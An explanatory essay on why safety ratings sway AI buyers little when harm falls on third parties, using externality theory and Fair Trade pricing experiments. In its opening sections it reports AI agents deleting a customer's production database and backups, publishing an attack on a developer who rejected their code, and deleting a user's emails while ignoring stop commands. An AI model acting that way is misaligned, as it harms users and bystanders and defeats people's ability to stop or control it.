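# Why buyers pay little for AI safety when the harm falls on third parties

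## What does it mean for a harm to fall on someone other than the buyer?

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on third parties, people who neither bought nor sold the product, and that the price leaves out. The usual example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing, when neither the factory owner nor his customers are charged for the damage. AI products also have externalities. These matter for one proposal to make AI safer by publishing safety ratings (scores or grades that compare products or developers on safety) and letting customers reward the safer ones. Whether customers will do so depends partly on who would suffer the harm that the rating measures. If a buyer mainly considers harms to herself, a rating that mostly concerns other people's losses won't change her choice.

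One purchase can harm both the buyer and other people. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of its customer PocketOS, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. (An agent is an AI program that takes actions for a user as well as answering questions.) PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, bore much of the damage. It lost its data, and its founder, Jer Crane, called in lawyers. But the deletion also harmed the rental firms and their customers, who had not chosen Cursor. The firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could find no record of people who were arriving to pick up a car.

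Even here, the two kinds of harm overlap a little. A rental firm that loses bookings can complain to PocketOS or stop paying it, so PocketOS, which picked the agent, bears some of the firm's loss. A driver stranded at the counter has no dealings with PocketOS. A buyer internalises a loss when it bears the loss itself and so takes it into account when choosing. PocketOS internalised its own loss fully, its clients' loss in part and the drivers' loss hardly at all.

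### Pigou's missing cost and Coase's bargain

The standard account of such cases goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He distinguished the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets out of it, from the social net product, which is everything it yields to anyone, losses included. Businesses base their decisions on the private figure. The two differ when someone providing a paid service to one person incidentally helps or harms others, and nobody can make the beneficiaries pay or get the injured compensated. Smoke in large towns, for example, damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on washing, cleaning and artificial light. Pigou listed smoke prevention among the under-rewarded investments, because the owner who cleans up his chimney bears the whole expense while the town gets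 the benefit. Safety work on an AI system is under-rewarded in the same way whenever the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers.

Pigou added that buyer and seller cannot close the gap by changing their contract, because the injured person is not a party to it. A landlord and a tenant can, because both are parties to theirs. PocketOS could have demanded better terms from its suppliers, but the driver at the counter would still have had no claim under them. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that cause harm nobody is charged for and subsidize those that do good nobody pays for. He cited the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads that motorists wore out.

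Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this analysis started from the wrong question. He argued that harm is reciprocal: stopping the factory's smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the factory, so the question is which harm is greater. He showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle this for themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys a further $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so adding the steer means giving up that $3. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law affects which of them ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

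Later economists named this result the Coase theorem. According to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Coase did not intend to propose a theorem and used costless bargaining as a "convenient fiction" to expose an equally fictional Pigouvian tradition. Coase himself called the assumption "very unrealistic", since people who want to bargain must find out whom to deal with, tell them so, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side keeps it.

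An incident in February 2026 shows how early in that list a victim of AI can get stuck. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python library Matplotlib, turned down code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an attack on him, which Tom's Hardware described as combative in *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. Shambaugh did not know whom to deal with. His summary, quoted in *Malicious AI* (Schneier 2026), referred to an agent "of unknown ownership". The agent's human operator came forward only about a week later, as Slashdot reported in *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*, and disclosed that the agent had been switching between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. One reader of Schneier's blog doubted that the agent had acted without supervision. That matters for deciding whom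 to blame, but the damage fell on Shambaugh either way. He also could not have bargained in advance, because he had no way of knowing that he would be the victim.

Shambaugh was one man with a complaint and a blog. The difficulty gets much worse when there are millions of possible victims, each facing a small chance of loss. One reason is that their protection is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Pigou's example, borrowed from Henry Sidgwick, was a lighthouse, which serves passing ships that no one could conveniently charge a toll. If some of the people at risk from an AI system pooled their money and paid its buyer to choose a safer one, those who had paid nothing would be just as safe, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Coase also saw that bargaining has limits in such cases. He wrote that government regulation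 is particularly likely to be an improvement where smoke affects a great many people, though he believed that economists generally overrated regulation.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts wrote with technical feedback from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In their example, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the system.

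### What a buyer will pay for safety

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give up, in money or convenience, to get a feature. Researchers can estimate it by offering people a choice of plans whose features and prices vary at random, then calculating what price difference would offset each feature. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) did this for AI assistants and estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their data out of training, all of which benefit the person who pays.

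For a safer product in general, the most that a buyer will pay on top of the price of a less safe one is

*highest premium = harm avoided for herself + (weight she gives to others × harm she believes her purchase spares them)*

Harm here means expected harm, the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Someone who dreads a rare but ruinous loss may pay more than its expected harm to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. This raises the value she places on her own protection, but not the weight she gives to other people's losses. That weight is 0 for a buyer who is indifferent to those losses and 1 for a buyer who minds them as much as her own. It is negative for a buyer who wants the product in order to harm strangers, like the novice Kashif (2026) described in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. A safeguard that protected the 14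 companies would have made the product worth less to him.

How much a buyer will pay to protect third parties depends partly on how much harm she believes her purchase prevents. A company that runs a safer customer-service agent can fairly assume that it protects the people its agent deals with. But when the harm comes from how a developer trains or releases its models, one customer among millions may reason that the developer will carry on whether or not she subscribes, and so think her purchase prevents almost no harm, however much she cares about the victims.

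An invented example shows how the formula works. A company is choosing between two AI systems, A and B. B lowers expected harm by $100,000 a year compared with A. Of that, $30,000 would have hit the company itself and $70,000 would have hit outsiders. The manager who decides counts a dollar of other people's losses as 5 cents of her own. Her ceiling is therefore

$30,000 + (0.05 × $70,000) = $33,500.

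B costs $50,000 a year more than A, so she buys A. Society is worse off, because the extra $50,000 would have prevented $100,000 of harm. At any premium between $33,500 and $100,000, she turns B down even though it is worth the extra money to society as a whole. Above $100,000, she is right to turn it down. Her small concern for others changes her choice only if the premium is between $30,000 and $33,500. To buy B at a $50,000 premium, she would have to value strangers' losses at almost 29 cents on the dollar, nearly six times as much as she does.

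If instead $70,000 of the harm fell on her and $30,000 on outsiders, her ceiling would be $71,500 and she would readily buy B. The total harm and her character would be the same, but she would bear more of the harm herself.

In principle, the outsiders could strike Coase's bargain with the buyer and pay her to choose B. Buying B would leave her $16,500 worse off and the outsiders $70,000 better off, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both sides. But if the outsiders are a million people, each would need to send her less than 2 cents to avoid an expected loss of 7 cents a year, and a stamp costs more than that loss.

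A company with no concern for strangers may still buy a good deal of safety, because other people's harm can reach its accounts by another route. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Once a firm adopts the model, its cost per unit of output is

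*c = a + b / n^β*

where *n* is the effective amount of data that has gone into safety training, *β* measures how quickly such training pays off, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much money imperfect training costs the firm. Accidents enter the sum as lost reputation or regulatory penalties. It follows that a harm which nobody traces to the firm, and which no regulator punishes, adds nothing to *b* and gives the firm no reason to pay for more *n*.

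Within these limits, Tsoy finds that competition generally drives the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider further up the chain may invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates. The model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, where any one firm is likely to bear the smallest share of the harm.

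### Three reasons to ignore a rating

A buyer who reads a poor safety rating and buys the product anyway may have any of three reasons, which are easy to confuse because the sales figures look the same for each.

The harm from a purchase may fall on people other than the buyer. For example, a manager might buy AI system A because it saves her $50,000, when any harm would fall on strangers. If she has read its safety rating correctly and believes it, a more accurate or better publicised rating would not change her choice. Her choice would change only if her own costs changed, for example through a tax or legal liability, or if she came to care more about strangers.

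The buyer may also be unable to see the harm. If B cost only $20,000 more than A, it would be a bargain for her on selfish grounds alone, but she would pay no premium if she thought the two systems were equally safe. A good rating would give her the information she lacks, but it is uncertain whether AI ratings are good enough to do so. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of what they know about their systems to themselves, and that results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, do not reliably predict behaviour in use. They cite a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A rating based on those benchmarks would have given both kinds of model similar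 grades.

The buyer may also misjudge a harm that falls on her. Suppose B still costs $20,000 more than A, and she has all the facts but estimates her own expected loss at $10,000 when it is really $30,000. Her ceiling drops to $13,500, so she buys A and ends up worse off. People do not always make this mistake. In the experiment behind *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. But the authors doubt that many real verification labels could send so strong a signal.

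Outside a laboratory it is hard to tell whether a buyer has misjudged a risk. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that in February 2026 an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and ignored her commands to stop. She must have been better informed than most users, but she may still have underrated the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and been unlucky. A single bad outcome cannot show which.

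A rating can also shift sales towards the safer product because buyers misunderstand it. A single grade for B would reflect the whole $100,000 without showing the manager how much of it falls on her company and how much on everyone else. If she took all of it to be her own risk, she would pay the $50,000, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she did so out of concern for strangers.

### The claim and what would count against it

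The claim being tested is that safety ratings affect demand mostly when the buyer is the one at risk. In the formula, buyers give little weight to harm to others, so a dollar of harm changes purchases much more when it would fall on the buyer than on a stranger. Buyers can still have some concern for others under this claim, as the manager does.

The claim would be doubtful if buyers regularly spent substantially more of their own money on features that protect only third parties. If buyers valued avoiding a dollar of harm to others at 5 cents, that would fit the claim. At 30 cents they would already have bought system B, and a value close to a dollar would refute the claim. It would also weaken the claim if buyers ignored clear and credible ratings of dangers to themselves, because who bears the harm would then explain little about when ratings work. In either case, survey answers are weaker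 evidence than purchases, since people can express concern for strangers without spending anything.

Customers who have dropped an AI developer over harm to others are the most direct test of the claim that buyers pay little to prevent such harm, but also the hardest to interpret. Many business customers have a reputation to lose, and in Tsoy's model that alone can make a firm pay to prevent harm to other people. A company that leaves because it fears being named in the press alongside the developer is protecting itself, so its departure is consistent with the claim. It is harder to reconcile the claim with a customer who drops her preferred product over a harm that nobody would ever have connected with her.

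## How much do people pay to spare others harm?

Shops already sell products with labels certifying that people other than the buyer have been treated decently. The best known is Fair Trade. Its rules forbid forced and child labour, and certified farmers receive a premium on top of the market price or a guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher. A coffee farmer is not strictly a third party, because he sold the beans, but his poverty doesn't harm the shopper. She therefore faces the same decision as someone whose purchase may harm a stranger, which is whether to pay extra for another person's sake.

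A buyer of Fair Trade coffee can't check what she is paying for by drinking it. Economists call a feature that buyers can't verify even after using the product a credence attribute, and it sells only if someone they trust vouches for it. How an AI system treats people other than its user is mostly a credence attribute too, so Fair Trade is a reasonable place to look for evidence on safety ratings.

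### Two coffees in 26 American stores

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports probably the most careful of these tests. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers worked with a large grocery chain in 26 of its New England stores. They chose its two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both sold from bins. In half the stores the bins got a two-inch Fair Trade label. In the other half they got a placebo label of the same size and colour with only the brand name, because earlier research suggested that shoppers respond even to meaningless labels. After four weeks the stores swapped labels, so each store could be compared with itself. The researchers had first matched the stores in pairs on sales and location, so the two groups were alike to begin with.

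Sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the placebo. The blend gained about 13% and the French Roast about 8%, though the French Roast figure is statistically weaker. Some of the gain probably came from buyers switching from a darker, uncertified French Roast, whose sales fell by about 9%. Total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6%, which could be chance. The placebo did not reduce sales, since stores that began with it sold as much as they had before the experiment.

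The chain charged the same for its Fair Trade coffees as for similar uncertified ones, so a customer who cared even slightly about farmers could choose Fair Trade at no extra cost. The first experiment therefore shows that the average shopper gives some weight to other people, but it provides very little evidence of how much.

The chain's own records of how customers reacted when it cut the price of a coffee for a week still allow a rough estimate. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales change when a price rises by 1%, and for these coffees without Fair Trade messages it was around −4. A store could therefore have raised sales by 10% by cutting the price about 2.5%, or 29 cents a pound, so the label was worth about as much to customers as a 29-cent discount. This estimate may be too low, because if some people stocked up during the promotions, their normal response to price is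 weaker than −4. At an elasticity of −2, the label would have been worth a little under 60 cents.

The second experiment tested whether shoppers would pay more for the label. Hainmueller and colleagues raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound in half the stores, with a sign reading "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" The other stores kept the old prices and had a sign reading "Support Fair Trade!" The groups again swapped after four weeks. Without the "Fair Price" sign, shoppers might have assumed that the higher price meant better coffee.

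French Roast sales were 2% higher at $12.99 than at $11.99, when an ordinary coffee with an elasticity of −4 would have lost about a third of its sales. The estimate is imprecise, and a fall of around 13% would also fit the data, but that is still much less than a third. Sales of the blend fell 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Its elasticity was −3.3, close to what it had been without any Fair Trade message, so the reason given for the higher price seems to have made hardly any difference to these customers. Many of them apparently switched to Colombian Supremo, the only other bin coffee still at $10.99, whose sales rose by roughly 16%, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

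For the store, this would have meant about 11% more revenue from the French Roast and about 24% less from the blend. The simplest explanation is that the blend's buyers, who had picked one of the cheapest coffees in the shop, were already choosing on price. The researchers compared stores in higher-income and lower-income areas to test whether French Roast buyers were richer, but the result was inconclusive. They had no data on individual customers, so they also could not tell whether the same people kept buying French Roast or new buyers replaced those who left.

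### What happened in other shops

A German trial found less evidence that information helps. Andorfer and Liebe (2014), in *Do Information, Price, or Morals Influence Ethical Consumption?*, compared sales of Fair Trade coffee in three supermarkets before and after three interventions: information about Fair Trade, a moral appeal, and a 20% price cut. Only the price cut had a statistically significant effect. The trial had only three shops and no random assignment, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of information or the moral appeal. But the result would also make sense if most customers who ignored Fair Trade coffee already knew roughly what it was and did not want to pay for it, since a discount would then help and more publicity would not.

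The same researchers surveyed the customers and found that a personal norm, a person's own sense of what they ought to do, was the strongest predictor of both reported and observed Fair Trade purchases. So some customers' sense of obligation was reflected in what they bought, but the moral appeal did not measurably increase their number.

Other tests put labelled goods next to cheaper unlabelled ones. *Ethical differentiation and market behavior* (Rode, Hogarth and Le Menestrel, 2006) summarises two of them. At two Home Depot stores in Oregon, plywood with an environmental label took 37% of sales when it cost 2% more than the unlabelled plywood next to it. In a Michigan department store, researchers put a "good working conditions" label on one of two groups of otherwise equivalent sports socks. At a premium of 40%, nearly a quarter of the socks sold carried the label, and that share changed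 when the premium changed.

The share of sock buyers who paid 40% more, a quarter, is the highest figure of its kind here, but it is hard to interpret. Interviews showed that more than half of the buyers had either not noticed the label or not understood it. Some may have paid the extra 40% by accident, while some who took the cheaper pair might have paid more had they known what the label meant. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and the sales data don't show which is larger.

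The results of a trial in New York City ran further against the idea that ethical demand falls as the price rises. In this trial, which Hiscox worked on before the grocery experiment, a store labelled some towels and candles as made under fair labour standards. Sales of the labelled brands rose by around 10% at unchanged prices, and by 16 to 33% when the store also raised their prices by 10 to 20%. One possible reason is that customers took the higher price as a sign of quality, a confusion the later coffee sign was meant to prevent. Hainmueller and colleagues themselves list this trial among earlier field experiments whose design could not separate the effect of the label from differences between products or changes over time. They make the same criticism of the sock experiment.

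In *Do ethical consumers care about price?*, Arnot, Boxall and Cash worked with a coffee vendor on a university campus. Over several days, they varied the prices of a Fair Trade coffee from Nicaragua and a Colombian coffee of similar quality, both brewed. Buyers of the Fair Trade coffee responded less to price than buyers of the Colombian coffee. That agrees with the French Roast result, and both results could reflect a group of committed customers who would have bought the certified coffee at any reasonable price.

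Shelf prices are a poorer guide. British supermarkets charged about 11% more for coffee with a green, organic or Fair Trade label, according to one estimate that Hainmueller and colleagues cite. But a price premium only shows what people who still buy the product are prepared to pay. It leaves out everyone who bought something else because of the price, and it depends on what the shop decided to charge.

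### A market built in a laboratory

Studies in real shops leave it unclear who saw the label and what they thought it meant. Rode and colleagues avoided this problem by setting up a small market at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, where students played with real money. Each session had three students acting as producers and six as consumers. In each of 15 rounds, the producers set their prices, then each consumer had to buy three units from whichever producers she liked and kept the money she didn't spend. Each unit cost producers A and B 20 in the experiment's currency and cost producer C 25.

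In two of the three versions, the consumers learned that C's costs were higher because C met the conditions of an organisation that fights child labour. The experimenters donated the 5 units of extra cost to a real organisation of this kind, making the transfer online at the end of the session while the participants watched. The consumers knew that the extra cost was 5 in one of these versions but not in the other. In the third version, C's costs were higher for no stated reason and nothing was donated. Each version had 54 participants.

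| What consumers knew about C | C's share of sales in rounds when it was dearest | C's share of all sales | Average price paid to C | Average price paid to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets child labour standard, extra cost stated | 17% | 21% | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Meets child labour standard, extra cost not stated | 27% | 31% | 31.7 | 23.6 |
| Higher cost, no reason given | 2% | 15% | 38.7 | 27.3 |

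The first column matters most. When C was the most expensive producer and had no ethical reason for its higher price, almost nobody bought from it. With the child labour standard, it kept between a sixth and a quarter of the market. These buyers gave up money they could have taken home, even though the product was otherwise identical. The prices in the last two columns are less informative because they mix rounds when all producers charged a lot with rounds when all charged little. In the third version, for example, C sold 87% of its units in rounds when it had the lowest price, so its high average price does not mean that people were paying a premium.

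The second row shows, surprisingly, that consumers bought more from the ethical producer when they did not know how much its standard cost. C also earned more than its competitors in that version, but less than them when the cost was known. This could be chance, since each version had only six sessions. But buyers may also be more willing to pay for a good deed when they don't know its cost, because knowing it lets them compare what they give up with what the other side gets.

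Students of business and economics paid smaller premiums than students of other subjects. The sums were small, with participants earning about €8 on average plus €5 for turning up. A student who gives up part of €8 in a session about child labour has shown that she will make a small sacrifice when the issue is put in front of her. She may behave differently in a supermarket, where she has many products to choose from and nobody has explained the label.

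### What people say they would pay

Surveys usually produce higher figures. *Do Consumers Care About Ethics?* (De Pelsmacker, Driesen and Rayp, 2005) reports one of the more cautious surveys, of 808 Belgians. It used conjoint measurement, a method much like the one behind the estimates for AI assistant plans, instead of asking people directly whether they cared about farmers. On average, respondents would accept a 10% premium for a Fair Trade label on coffee. The actual premium in Belgium was 27%, which one in ten respondents would pay.

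The 10% average describes few of these people. About 11% of the sample were the study's "fair-trade lovers", who were more idealistic and less conventional than the rest and mostly between 31 and 44 years old. Another 40% were "likers", who were also more idealistic but otherwise resembled the average consumer. The label mattered little to the remaining half or so. A seller who raised the price by the average 10% would be charging too much for that half and too little for the lovers.

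In other surveys, people's answers are further from what they buy. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and over half said a dollar or more. When Hainmueller and colleagues did their own study, Fair Trade coffee made up just over 3% of the American retail coffee market. Not every shop stocked it, so some of the people who said yes may never have had the chance to buy it, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

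The gap between what people say they would pay and what they spend had not closed by 2020. In *Information Source and Content*, von Grafenstein, Iweala and Ruml (2021) asked 2,500 Germans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, education and income, how much more they would pay for a 100-gram chocolate bar if it had the Fairtrade label. The average answer was between 47 and 56 cents. Yet the study notes that Fairtrade products had only 1.7% of the market in Switzerland and 1.5% in Sweden, which are among the highest shares anywhere. The next section discusses why people promise so much more than they spend. Here, such answers serve as an upper bound on the premium.

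The German survey also tested how information affects buyers. Some respondents first read a leaflet stating that Fairtrade certification improves incomes and working conditions in cocoa farming, supposedly from the certifier, the government, a university or a supermarket chain. None of these leaflets raised the amount people said they would pay, although the ones from the government and the supermarket made them say they were more likely to buy Fairtrade products in future. Another leaflet, supposedly from the university, stated that certification makes no difference to farmers. It lowered people's stated intention to buy, whereas the university's positive leaflet had not raised it. So the harm that buyers believe their purchase prevents does seem to matter, as the formula for the highest premium assumes.

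Tully and Winer statistically pooled many such results in a meta-analysis. According to NYU Stern, where Winer chaired the marketing department, it covered 83 research papers and found that 60% of consumers would pay a premium for goods with a social or environmental benefit. The average premium was about 17%. People would pay more for benefits to humans, such as better labour standards, than for benefits to the environment. Safety ratings for AI would mostly concern harm to people, so on this evidence buyers would pay more for them than for environmental benefits. But two in five consumers would pay nothing extra, and the pooled average is only as reliable as the studies in it.

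### How large is the premium?

Most of the real-money results suggest that people will pay something extra to spare others harm, but that the money comes largely from a minority of buyers, and that the number willing to pay falls quickly as the price rises. In the Belgian survey too, only a tenth of respondents would pay a premium of 27%. The French Roast and the towels are exceptions to this quick fall. The French Roast is the stronger evidence, though its price rose by only 8% and nobody tested a 20% rise.

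This is hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers give little weight to other people's losses. Hainmueller and colleagues report that the Fair Trade premium for farmers was 20 cents a pound over the market price. Shoppers valued the label at roughly 29 cents, and those who kept buying French Roast at $12.99 paid a dollar more. Taken literally, these customers valued a farmer's 20 cents at more than 20 cents of their own money. That is a weight above 1, and even a weight near 1 is supposed to refute the claim.

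The literal reading assumes that the shopper knew about the 20 cents, but the bin did not show the figure. Certification also gives farmers more than the premium, including a price floor, credit before the harvest and a ban on child labour, and she may have been paying for those. Or she may not have been thinking about amounts at all. Economists call the satisfaction of having done something good a "warm glow", and a person can get it from a label without knowing how much good the purchase does. The laboratory result fits this, since people bought more when they did not know the cost. On eBay, however, where sellers can give part of the price to charity, similar items sold for more when the donation was larger, which is some evidence that buyers respond to the amount when they can see it.

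People do not seem to value strangers' money above their own, because their generosity soon runs out. Americans spent less than $5 each on all Fair Trade goods in 2011. Worldwide sales that year came to more than $6.6 billion, while the premiums that reached farming communities in 2012 were about $103 million, or roughly 1.6 cents for each dollar that customers spent. People appear to have a small budget for this sort of purchase, which they readily spend on a coffee or a pair of socks but do not increase to match the size of the harm.

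If that is right, the weight a buyer puts on harm to others is not constant. It may be high, even above 1, for small sums, and it falls to nearly nothing for large ones. The manager who turned down a $50,000 premium to save strangers $70,000 faced a sum far outside the range of these experiments, and the coffee results give no reason to think she would have acted differently. Someone choosing between two AI assistants at the same monthly price is much more like the coffee shopper, and a rating of each assistant's harm to others might sway them. A 10% increase in sales would be worth having for a developer, though people probably switch coffees more readily than software they are used to.

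This depends on the price staying the same, as it usually does for coffee. Certification can add so little to the cost of a finished bag that American retailers often absorb it and sell Fair Trade coffee at the ordinary price. Most customers who bought it were never asked to pay extra. An AI developer could do the same with protections that are cheap to provide. For expensive ones, it would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and the blend's sales fell 30% when its price rose by a dollar.

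## Why do people say they will pay more than they do?

Fair Trade coffee had about 3% of the American market when most coffee buyers said they would pay extra for it. Researchers use the term "attitude-behaviour gap" for the difference between what people say they will buy on ethical grounds and what they actually buy. The cause of the gap matters for safety ratings. A better label should narrow it if shoppers care about farmers but can't tell which coffee helps them, but won't help if they never meant to pay.

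*Words-Deeds Gap for the Purchase of Fairtrade Products* (Kossmann and Gomez-Suarez, 2019) reviewed 32 articles on the gap between what buyers say and what they do, and found explanations ranging from price to guilt to religion. Only 28% of the articles used random samples, so experiments that isolate one cause are a safer guide than a count of how many authors favour each explanation.

### Answers that cost nothing

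Someone who tells an interviewer that she would pay a dollar more for coffee can look generous without spending the dollar. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good social desirability bias. Auger and Devinney argued in *Do What Consumers Say Matter?* (2007) that ordinary surveys overstate ethical intentions because respondents can rate every good cause as important without giving anything up.

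One remedy is to make respondents choose between features. *Attitude Without Action* (Berberyan, Jastram and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2019 survey of 1,000 Germans about clothes. Respondents saw ten sets of four features and picked the most and least important in each. Some features were ethical, such as the absence of child labour, and others were ordinary, such as a low price. Respondents counted as having ethical attitudes if they chose ethical features as most important more often than as least important. Of these 728 people, 429 (59%) had not bought ethical clothing.

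A gap remains even when respondents have to make trade-offs. The test was fairly lenient, since a margin of one set in ten was enough to pass. The study also relied on self-reported purchases. People who exaggerate their principles may also exaggerate their purchases, in which case the true gap is wider.

### Preferring not to know

Some buyers avoid finding out whether a product harms anyone, because knowing would make them feel obliged to act. Ehrich and Irwin tested this in *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information* (2005). Participants were less likely to ask about a product's ethical features, such as whether its wood came from a rainforest, than to use that information when the researchers provided it. Indifference doesn't explain this gap, because participants who didn't care about rainforests would have ignored the information even when they were given it.

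Dana, Weber and Kuang found a similar evasion with real money in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version of their game, a student could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose $5 each. In another version, the student saw only his own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was also better for the stranger. The student could click a button to find out which, for free.

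Nearly half of the students did not click. When the payoffs were in fact the same as in the basic game, fewer than 40% chose $5 each. A student who took the $6 without clicking could tell himself that he might have helped the stranger. The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain if the students in the basic game had simply wanted the stranger to do well. Many of them seem to have wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair.

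### Price, availability and distrust

Shoppers usually give ordinary reasons for not paying more. *Increasing Consumers’ Purchase Intentions Toward Fair-Trade Products Through Partitioned Pricing* (Bürgin and Wilken, 2021) reviews earlier research and identifies the higher price as a major reason why people don't buy Fair Trade goods. Other studies cite poor availability, low quality or a lack of information.

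Ethical shoppers face these obstacles too. Berberyan and colleagues compared the 429 people who had not acted on their ethical attitudes with the 299 who had. The two groups did not differ significantly in how expensive, inconvenient or hard to find they thought ethical clothes were. But the people who had not acted saw less personal benefit in buying ethically, and felt less social pressure to do so, than those who had. Their ethical attitudes were almost as strong, averaging 6.9 out of 10 against 7.5.

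Price still matters. Two people can agree that a shirt is expensive when only one of them can easily afford it, and in the German survey people with higher incomes were more likely to act on their attitudes. Bartling, Valero and Weber found the same effect in a laboratory market where they set the buyers' incomes. When buyers had more money, a larger share of their purchases was socially responsible.

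Sellers can also make the same price easier to accept. Bürgin and Wilken divided the price of a Fair Trade product into a base price and a separate Fair Trade component. In their test with real purchases, Fair Trade sales were 20% higher with the divided price. When the seller explained the component, buyers seemed to respond because the price looked more transparent and therefore fairer. Without an explanation, the effect seemed to come from the price they remembered. People often remember a divided price as lower than it was, so some of the extra sales may have come from a mistake about the price.

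Distrust is harder to separate from these other reasons, because a shopper who doubts the label will also think the price is too high. In the German chocolate survey, a leaflet claiming that certification did nothing for farmers lowered people's intention to buy. *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler, 2018) describes a laboratory study in which firms added charitable donations to their products. Certification made the market more efficient only when a third party provided it.

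### One purchase among millions

A shopper may also keep her money because she thinks that buying the better product won't change anything. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, worked out how far she would be right. Economists usually assume that a small buyer can ignore her effect on the market price. That is a good assumption if she cares only about her own spending, but a buyer who wants to reduce a harm also has to consider how everyone else will respond to the change in price, however small.

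Suppose that growing coffee pollutes a river. If the price rose by a dollar a pound, growers would produce 2,000 more pounds a year and drinkers would buy 1,000 fewer. A woman who cares about the river now buys 3 pounds less a year. The price falls by a tenth of a cent, so other drinkers buy 1 pound more, and growers produce only 2 pounds less.

The size of the market makes no difference to this result. In a market a thousand times larger, the price would fall by a thousandth as much, but a thousand times as many drinkers would respond to it. Together they would still buy one extra pound. The share of her sacrifice that is left after everyone has responded is

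*r = s / (s + d)*

where *s* is how strongly supply responds to price and *d* is how strongly other buyers' demand does. In the example, *r* is 2/3. A buyer who understands this keeps buying until the last pound is worth to her

*price + k × r*

where *k* is how much she minds the harm from one pound. If she minds it as much as losing $3, she behaves as though it were $2. If she grew the coffee in her own garden, nobody else would respond, and she would count the full $3.

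Kaufmann and colleagues show that people in a competitive market would buy too much of a harmful product even if each of them minded the harm exactly as much as society should. Their formula for the highest premium a buyer would pay accounts for other buyers' responses, which reduce the harm her purchase prevents. She would therefore do too little even if the weight she gives to others were 1.

A buyer who cares about harm to others may still have no reason to pay more for a safer product when she chooses between two products, as she would with a safety rating. Suppose a clean and a dirty product are otherwise identical and sell at the same price, and everyone else buys whichever is cheaper. If she switches to the clean one, its price rises slightly and somebody else moves to the dirty one. The quantities produced don't change, so her switch doesn't reduce the harm and she has no reason to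 pay extra. Since every buyer can reason this way, the clean product earns no premium, even if they all care about the harm. This is the only stable outcome in the model if the two products do similar amounts of harm. If the difference is large enough, there can also be an outcome in which the clean product costs more and the buyers who care most pay for it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The offset is small when producers can easily expand output. Software companies can usually add customers without raising prices, though a shortage of computing capacity would make that harder. The model assumes many competing sellers, and Kaufmann and colleagues expect a different result when firms have market power, as the largest AI developers do. They add that the offset might even reverse if a purchase influences a firm's later decisions, which is what advocates of safety ratings hope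 for.

The theory also assumes that buyers think this way, and many don't. In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans how total consumption would change if they changed their own, for example by using 200 gallons less fuel a year or switching 10 pounds of coffee to Fair Trade. On average, 54% expected total consumption to change by the same amount as their own. Another 38% expected it to change by less, and most of these expected no change. Among those who explained why their effect would be smaller, the belief that they were too small to matter was more common than the belief that other buyers would make up the difference.

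A belief that one purchase changes nothing could therefore explain the behaviour of a large minority but not of most people. Kaufmann and colleagues found this belief more often among younger and Republican-leaning respondents, and suggest that people who dislike climate policy may have a motive to think their own efforts are useless.

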